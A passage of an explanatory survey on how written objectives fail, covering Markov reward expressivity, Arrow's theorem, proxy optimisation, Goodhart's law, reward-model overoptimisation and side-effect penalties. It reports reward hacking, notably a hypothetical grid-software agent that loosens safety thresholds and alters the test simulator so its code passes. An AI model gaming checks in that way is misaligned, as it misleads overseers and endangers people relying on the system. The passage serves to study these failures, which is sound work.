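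For a designer, the most useful reply is to use several functions at once. Suppose one function scores the legal career 10 and the musical career 8, and another scores them 8 and 10. One option counts as better only if it scores higher on both. A raise that adds one point to the legal career makes it 11 against 8 on one function and 9 against 10 on the other. The improved legal career beats the original on both functions, but the functions still rank it and the musical career in opposite orders, which is Raz's pattern. The small-improvement argument rules out a single score for such choices, but a solver can still eliminate every option that another option beats on all the functions and leave the choice among the rest to the person.

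### Agents that act over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a number called a reward after each step and tries to maximise the total, usually counting later rewards for less. Most systems use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered tasks that separate acceptable policies, or rules for choosing actions, from unacceptable ones, tasks that rank policies, and tasks that rank sequences of steps. For each kind, they proved that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward that works.

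The paper's smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Similarly, a commuter might have two roads between home and work, one by the river and one through the woods, and want to take one in the morning and the other in the evening, in either order. A Markov reward can give points for each road in each direction, but those points can't depend on which road the commuter used earlier.

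| Morning | Evening | Points | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Woods | m₁ + e₂ | Yes |
| Woods | River | m₂ + e₁ | Yes |
| River | River | m₁ + e₁ | No |
| Woods | Woods | m₂ + e₂ | No |

The two acceptable plans total m₁ + m₂ + e₁ + e₂ points, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable plans scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of points can rank the plans correctly. Discounting the evening's points doesn't help, because it changes e₁ and e₂ by the same factor in every row.

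Not every environment has such a task. In an environment with a single state, giving 1 to acceptable actions and 0 to the rest always works, so Abel and Ho (2026) are wrong to summarise the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals* as applying to every environment. But the problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

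Bowling and colleagues identified what a goal must satisfy for a Markov reward to express it. The four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern already guarantee a reward if it can depend on the whole history: each step earns the change in utility that it causes. For a Markov reward, they add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history h that begins with step t is then

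u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. An extra step at the start can weaken a preference or erase it, but never reverse it.

A driver who will accept at most two difficult turns violates this fifth condition. Suppose the driver can take a quick route home with two difficult turns or a slow route with none, and prefers the quick one. If both routes now begin with the same additional difficult turn, the quick route has three, and the driver prefers the slow one.

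### What a richer state can fix

Adding the relevant history to the state removes this kind of limit. If the state records the morning's road, a reward can give the commuter a point for using the other road in the evening. A tally of difficult turns works the same way. Designers often use a reward machine for this, which *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines as a finite set of memory states that summarises the history relevant to the reward. But according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines can't express requirements over infinite sequences, such as returning to a charging station again and again forever.

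Recording the complete history would cover every goal that meets the four original conditions, but Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward. In that case, a reward function exists, and someone may be able to write it, but the agent can't use it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three common types of goal and found that Markov rewards can't express most of them. They required the reward to rank all policies correctly, not only make the right one best. If the designer wants only one particular deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate justify the stricter standard by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. That is a good reason for learning agents, but it matters much less for a route planner that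 searches exhaustively.

A richer state helps with some of these goals more than others. Risk aversion is one it helps with. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2,000,000, and the driver who preferred a certain 30 minutes made a similar choice. Skalse and Abate prove that the usual formulas for risk aversion can't be turned into Markov rewards. Recording the total so far in the state fixes this, because the reward for each step can then be the change in the utility of the total.

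Another type of goal concerns what the agent is able to do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one map, a designer can work out which places have no way back and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate show that no single reward expresses this goal for every map. They think that working out a separate reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for unknown environments. That objection doesn't apply to a road planner, which already has a map and can use it to find the dead ends.

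The third type combines several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can represent such a combination only if the combination is a weighted sum, which excludes limits, worst-case rules and strict priorities. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem with limits to the independence and continuity conditions. The three routes from the section on planning for one driver illustrate this. The direct route takes 20 minutes with 8 on side streets, the mixed route takes 25 with 5, and the main roads take 28 with none. A driver who wants to travel as quickly as possible while averaging at most 5 minutes on side streets must choose the mixed route over the direct one.

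Suppose a coin flip sends the driver along the main roads half the time. Combined with the mixed route, this averages 26.5 minutes, with 2.5 on side streets. Combined with the direct route, it averages 24 minutes, with 4 on side streets. Both satisfy the limit, so the driver now prefers the direct route, and this reversal violates independence. Adding detail to the state can't fix this, because the limit applies to an average over many trips, not to any single trip. A solver can still handle the limit easily as a constraint.

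Strict priorities violate continuity. If no saving in time could justify any extra risk to a child, then no mixture of risk and time is exactly as good as the safe option. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows how to represent such preferences with a list of numbers, where the second number matters only when two options tie on the first.

### Three passengers and one car

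Ana, Ben and Cleo are sharing a car and can take the coast road, the forest road or the motorway. Each has a clear ranking:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Coast | Forest | Motorway |
| Ben | Forest | Motorway | Coast |
| Cleo | Motorway | Coast | Forest |

Ana and Cleo prefer the coast to the forest, Ana and Ben prefer the forest to the motorway, and Ben and Cleo prefer the motorway to the coast. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so no scoring function can represent the group's preferences. The coast would have to score higher than the forest, the forest higher than the motorway, and the motorway higher than the coast. If the friends vote on two roads and then put the winner against the third, the third road always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the route.

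The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. In its standard form, his theorem covers any finite group of two or more people with at least three options, whose members may rank the options in any way. No rule can always turn their rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

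- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow's theorem supports the claim that no suitable function exists if "suitable" means meeting all these conditions. Each way around this result drops one of the conditions or uses more information.

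One way to avoid a circle is to assume that people's rankings have some structure. Suppose the friends all see the roads as running from scenic to fast, with the forest in the middle, and each likes a road less the further it is from their favourite. Cleo would then rank the forest above the coast, and the forest would beat both other roads by two to one. Majority voting never produces a circle when everyone's preferences have this shape and the number of voters is odd. But nobody can require Cleo's preferences, or anyone else's, to have this shape.

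Another approach is to let other options affect the comparison between two. The Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second. Suppose three of five friends rank the coast first, the forest second and the motorway third, while the other two rank the forest first, the motorway second and the coast third. The forest wins by 7 points to the coast's 6. If those two friends move the motorway to last place, the coast wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about the coast and the forest. This also gives people a reason to misreport their rankings.

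Arrow's rules use only the order of each person's preferences, so a third way out is to ask how strong they are. Say the friends score the roads from 0 to 10:

| | Coast | Forest | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cleo | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 12 |

Skalse and Abate describe a theorem by John Harsanyi that supports adding separate scores into a single total. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, and so does the group as a whole. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

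Someone has to choose the weights, because Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply them. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no fixed unit, so Cleo's scores represent her preferences just as well if they are all multiplied by three, but the motorway then wins with 32 points. Counting each car's harm to residents as 6 minutes of driving was also a choice of weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Arrow for the conclusion that a coherent ranking for society requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, and choosing the weights is one such judgement.

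Fixed weights also cause trouble over long periods if some people are more patient than others. If one person halves the value of each later year and another reduces it by only a tenth, equal weights today become about 19 to 1 in the patient person's favour after five years. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that rewards must depend on history as well as the current state, though in this simple case including the elapsed time in the state is enough.

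The friends could also do without a complete ranking, since they only need to choose one road for today. They could draw lots, take turns over several trips, or let the driver decide. Letting the driver decide breaks the condition against a single person deciding everything. That matters little among friends, but much more if a company is deciding how to route traffic through a town.

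## What optimisation does to what was left out

A written objective can leave out part of a goal and still rank ordinary options well, so people often don't notice the omission. But a solver looks for the highest-scoring option, and it can often raise the score by using up something the objective doesn't count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this does damage and how much.

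### Four attributes and one budget

In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they can't all be high at once, and each has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. It keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which in the long run gets as high as the resources allow.

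Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True value is A + B + C + D. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the site starts out diverse and pleasant but earns little.

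| A, B, C, D | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the proxy from 2 to 10 also raises true value from 16 to 20, the highest possible. After that, true value falls, fastest at the end. The last step adds only 0.14 to the proxy but lowers true value by 1.86, about 13 times as much.

This happens because each attribute is squared in the budget, so the higher an attribute already is, the more of the budget each further unit uses. When A is 7 and C is 1, a small increase in revenue uses as much of the budget as an increase in diversity seven times as large. A designer would not accept that trade, but the solver makes it because the proxy includes only revenue.

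Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, if the process settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. To prove this, suppose the site has settled and diversity is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the budget, which the robot could use to raise revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the site can't have settled. The proof doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about diversity.

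The final state isn't necessarily worse than the initial one. A site that starts at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07) ends with the same true value it started with, 14.1, whereas one that starts at (5, 5, 5, 5) loses value from the first step.

### Losses without a limit

The floor at 0 limits the damage in this example, but the second theorem covers cases where the floors can be much lower. For any level of true value, however bad, there is a set of states that are at least that good and that the resources allow. The theorem requires every such set to be compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit within it. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value down to the chosen level or below, as long as the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If it fails, then for some proxy the robot can keep raising its score while true value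 keeps returning to an acceptable level.

A case with two attributes shows why diminishing returns matter. Let x be the attribute in the proxy and y the one left out. Neither has a floor, but x + y can't exceed 0. Suppose the person's loss is 2^(−x) + 2^(−y), so that each extra unit of an attribute matters less than the one before. The loss is 2 at x = 0 and y = 0, just over 1,024 at x = 10 and y = −10, and over a million at x = 20 and y = −20. If true value is instead x + y, the robot can push x up and y down forever and true value stays at 0, because each unit of y lost is worth as much as the unit of x gained.

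The harm therefore comes from trades that get worse the further they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's sensitivity, which is the true value gained from a small increase in the attribute divided by the extra resources the increase uses. They prove that the condition holds if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows and the value and cost functions meet two technical requirements.

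Diminishing returns are common, so it is realistic to assume them. It is less realistic to assume that whatever the formula leaves out can decline without limit. A town's streets can't lose more trees than they have, so the loss from leaving trees out of a formula is finite, though it can still be severe. The theorem is better read as a warning about the direction of change than as a forecast of infinite harm.

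### Stopping early and revising the proxy

The website's designers would get the best possible site if they stopped the robot when the proxy reached 10. But the proxy rises steadily from 2 to 14.1, so they can't tell from it when to stop. They need separate information about diversity and well-being, even if only from an occasional survey.

Being able to switch the robot off isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the best guaranteed result with such a robot is a gain of zero, achieved by switching it off immediately. They then assume the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this helps it raise the proxy.

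If the robot is efficient, the designers can choose a proxy that is safe for a while. The proxy should include the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities and weight them correctly against each other. Close to the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases true value. The designers can let the robot make a small change, then recalculate the sensitivities and issue a new proxy. The paper shows that every step increases true value if the robot moves slowly relative to the time between revisions.

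The guarantee can stop applying before the site is as good as possible. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes and the site is at (4, 4, 4, 7.21), with a true value of 19.2. The three lowest attributes have the same sensitivity, so there is no single most sensitive pair to choose, and the guarantee no longer applies.

A different kind of revision reaches 20. At each step, the proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot must leave the others unchanged. The robot first evens out a 4 and the 7.21, which gives (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83). Evening out a 4 and a 5.83 makes both 5, and doing the same with the other pair gives (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method reaches the best state whenever the value and cost functions are suitably smooth and curved.

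Freezing the unmentioned attributes without revising the proxy is safe but can be useless. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units in the budget. If both are frozen, A + B can't rise above its current value of 2.

These results are a good reason to revise objectives, but doing so requires designers to know which attributes matter most at each step, including ones they can't easily measure. It also requires a robot that doesn't interfere with the revisions.

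### Proxies that can't be gamed

A solver can optimise some incomplete proxies as far as possible without lowering the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

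"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no increase in the proxy can make the house worse overall. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

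Rounding the values of the rooms can also be harmless or harmful. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning more rooms is then always better by both measures. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

These proxies are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. The proxy that omits the kitchen gives an average score of 0.5 to a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, but 0 to one that always cleans only the kitchen. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

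Skalse and colleagues prove that if a robot can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. If the robot can adjust those frequencies slightly in every direction, two reward functions with different weights will disagree about some adjustment. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the robot can still make these small adjustments.

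With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies almost always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding an exception for policies that lie along a single line. If the policies differ only in how often the robot cleans the attic, for example, every reward function favours more cleaning, favours less or ranks them all equally, so two reward functions can't partly match. The same paper extends the idea to a planner with the right objective but a wrong model of the world. On large sets of policies, any such planner will almost unavoidably prefer some policy that does worse in reality, and even a finite list doesn't guarantee a safe model. But the paper proves that planning over a short enough horizon keeps such mistakes below a chosen size.

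A route planner chooses from a finite list of definite routes, so the more encouraging theorem applies. But that theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, not that the software uses one.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it undervalues something wonderful that the robot would never do. They give the example of a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a test closer to what a designer would worry about. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the recommendation site fails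 if it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), because its true value drops from 16 to 14.1.

### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed the problem long before anyone proved theorems about reward functions. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the better-known wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

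David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- Regressional: the proxy differs from the goal, so choosing the highest score partly selects for the difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extremes. The recommendation site's proxy does this once it passes 10.
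- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. Streets with trees may tend to be quiet, but planting trees along a motorway won't make it so.
- Adversarial: other people manipulate the proxy for their own ends, as residents did when they reported fake accidents to a navigation app.

Regressional error alone is fairly harmless. Suppose the proxy equals true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. An option whose proxy score is some amount above average will then have a true value that is, on average, above average by

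that amount × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points above average. The score is too optimistic, but a higher score still means a better option on average.

Rare, large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose a solver draws n plans at random and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy ranks the plans perfectly, except that one plan in 10,000 has a flaw the formula doesn't cover. A flawed plan gets the top score, but its true value is −100.

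| Plans compared | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −6.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −62 |

The proxy is correct for 99.99% of plans in every row. Testing it on a few hundred random plans would probably find no errors, but a solver that searches widely will usually pick a plan the proxy gets wrong.

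In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. Under the weak form of the law, optimising the proxy further eventually becomes useless, and under the strong form it becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the proxy remains useful. Maier and colleagues, explaining these results, say the benign form occurs when very large values of the goal are more common than very large errors.

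Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal, and designers use a proxy because they don't have one. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their proofs, as they acknowledge, cover only particular families of distributions, so calling the strong form a plausible default for AI is a judgement rather than a proven result. Designers who can measure the goal on a sample don't need a formula for it. They could watch for the breaking point as they approach it, although that won't help if the first flawed plan is a disaster.

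### Measuring the turning point

A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. Developers then tune a language model to score well on the reward model. Asking people to judge every stage of the tuning would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

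They tried two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In the formulas below, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold score followed these curves, where α and β are constants fitted to the data:

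- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and loses the entire gain by d = α/β, twice as far. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

Larger proxy models and more data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Penalising that distance had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They noted that normally distributed noise alone can't explain the results, since the gold score would then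 never fall.

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and tune the language model directly on people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. A simple quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes over-optimisation as persisting across training methods and in systems that select among finished answers.

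Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the designer allows. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling, however cleverly the designer uses the data. The amount of safe optimisation therefore grows with the data, but very slowly. Since the gain grows roughly as √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000, the square of 600, multiplies it by only about 1.4.

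The experiments tested the square-root rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the best gain. But a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, so the experiments support slow growth in gains more strongly than they support this particular curve. The gold model also stood in for people, and another model's preferences may be easier for a language model to learn than a person's.

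### Objectives that score only the outcome

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot does harm because resources are scarce. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how much information an objective must contain to be safe. They study objectives that score only the outcome. Such objectives are attractive because a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Their results don't cover objectives that reward imitating people, because those score the agent's actions.

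Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. Designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

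One definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. Contemporary value is the best average result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for instance, would probably fall over and lie there. Primordial value is the best average result when a highly capable agent knows the environment but pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. A catastrophe is a result below some safety threshold between these two values.

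This definition of catastrophe is broader than the word suggests. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, and then any result worse than the robot lying on the floor counts as a catastrophe. The theorem is most worrying when the threshold is low and staying above it is still hard to guarantee.

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are independent of what the agent can bring about. For a capable agent to stay above the threshold t on average, the proxy must then contain at least D/a bits of information about the true reward, where

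D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result behind it. The attainability, a, is an agent's chance of bringing about the most attainable single outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. If t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte.

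Dividing by a matters so much because the designer writes the objective before the agent learns what is possible. Suppose only one outcome in a thousand is attainable and the designer can't predict which. The proxy then has to rank a good outcome first on about a thousand different lists of attainable outcomes, since the agent could face any of them.

The assumption of independent values is very strong, since it means that knowing one blackout is bad gives no information about whether the next one is bad. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes of equal value, so that *a* becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that *a* can remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable under the same conditions.

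This is the least convincing step. "No blackout this week" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and grid operators nearly always achieve one of them. If all those outcomes were equally good, a would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only a few bits. But they aren't equally good, since the agent that loosened the thresholds also had no blackout that week. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends on whether good outcomes form a few broad groups that a system can learn or are scattered among bad ones. The theorem assumes an answer without providing evidence for it.

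Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker agent can be both safe and useful, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best policies available without any knowledge, and let the agent maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from a random choice among those policies)

A small λ keeps the agent close to harmless behaviour and gives the proxy little influence over its choices, while a large λ lets the agent search further for a high score. However tight the limit on a proxy's information, some proxy within that limit does better than the contemporary value at some λ, provided that some of the starting policies can turn out better than others. Similarly, the solver with the rare flawed plans does better by comparing 10 or 100 plans than by taking one at random, but comparing 1,000 is disastrous. Designers can't learn from Goldilocks' Law which λ to use, or whether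 their own proxy is one of those that work.

### Omissions that do no harm

Incomplete objectives often do no damage. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which Pan and others deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Whether an omission matters depends partly on whether the missing attribute competes with those in the objective. Sometimes they improve together, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that they always compete. In the Italian traffic simulations, Google Maps routes cut emissions in Milan but raised them in Rome once enough cars followed them, so whether an omission is harmful can depend on place and scale.

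A constraint can protect an attribute that the proxy omits. If the recommendation site's designers required diversity and well-being to stay at 4 or above, unlimited optimisation of A + B would end at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4). The true value there is 19.7, close to the best possible and well above the initial 16. The designers would need to know that diversity matters and be able to measure it, but they wouldn't need to know exactly how much it is worth.

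A short list of options also limits the harm, since a solver can't choose anything worse than the worst item on the list, but this helps only if that item is tolerable. The navigation device stranded the Canadian couple in Nevada even though it was choosing only among roads on its map.

Finally, an objective does less harm if someone can check the answer before acting on it. Dantzig tasted the bouillon before adopting the menu, so the missing salt limit led only to a mouthful of salty water. The recommendation site, however, acts on each new ranking immediately, so its designers may learn about the loss of well-being only after the community has changed.

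## Limiting side effects nobody listed

A designer who expects a robot to pass a vase can penalize breaking it, but that protects only the vase. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase on the way. They argue that the designer really wants the robot to move the box and otherwise change as little as possible. A general penalty on change might achieve this because side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whatever the robot's task. People also tend to arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good.

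With such a penalty, the robot receives at each step

task reward − β × distance from a baseline

The designer has to choose the baseline (the state of the world to compare with), a way to measure distance from it, and the penalty's weight β. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues examine how these choices go wrong in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They prefer a weighted penalty to a ban on irreversible changes because some tasks require such changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

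### One room, two penalties

Suppose a room has two rows of three squares. A robot starts at the top left and must reach the top right, with a vase on the square between. The robot can wait or move one square at a time. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and each move subtracts 1. Walking over the vase scores 8 and going around by the bottom row scores 6, so without an added penalty the robot breaks the vase.

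The room has 11 possible states: five positions for the robot with the vase whole and six with it broken. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to these states:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, b is the baseline, c is the current state, and the sum covers every state s. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the robot can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. The penalty compares each move with waiting. A robot that waits can still reach all 11 states, but one that steps on the vase can reach only the six with a broken vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or 0.45. Going around the vase has no penalty, and the robot does so if β is above 4.4.

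Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to score on them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total the robot could get on auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that function. The robot's reward falls by λ times the penalty.

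Say one auxiliary function gives a point for each step that ends with the vase whole, another gives a point for each step that ends in the bottom-left square, and each step of delay reduces a point's value by a tenth. At the start, a robot that waits could still get totals of 10 and 9. Stepping on the vase reduces these to 0 and 8.1, for a penalty of 10.9/19, or 0.57. Stepping down to the bottom row raises the 9 to 10 and costs 1/19, or 0.05, because the formula counts gains as well as losses. Adding up the penalties along each route gives:

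| Route | Points before penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the vase | 8 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Around it | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

With attainable utility, the robot goes around if λ is above 4.2.

Random functions can also protect the vase, so the designer doesn't have to include one that rewards keeping it whole. This matters because the method is meant to protect things nobody listed. If a function gives each of the 11 states a random score, there is a 5/11 chance that the highest-scoring state has a whole vase, in which case breaking the vase puts that state out of reach. With five such functions, the chance that at least one gives its highest score to a state with a whole vase is 95%. Turner and colleagues likewise found that five random functions were enough in one of their test worlds.

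This probably won't carry over to a world with millions of states, where some state with a broken vase would usually score almost as high as the best one. For such a world, Turner and colleagues suggest using functions from related tasks, such as handling vases or cleaning. Designers would then again have to do some of the work of deciding what matters.

### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the robot starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the robot only has to cross the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so robots with either penalty took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.8.

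This problem goes away if the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the robot never acted, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But this comparison creates a new problem when the task is to prevent something. In a second test, the belt carried a vase towards its destruction, and the robot earned a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the penalty treated an intact vase as a deviation at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A robot without a penalty almost always left the vase safe.

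Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once a robot has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the robot has no reason to put it back. This baseline can miss delayed effects, because a vase the robot has just put on a belt is still whole one step later. The remedy is to simulate what happens if the robot acts and then stays idle, and compare that with what happens if it stays idle throughout.

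Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The robot wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then the designer has to define inaction separately for each task.

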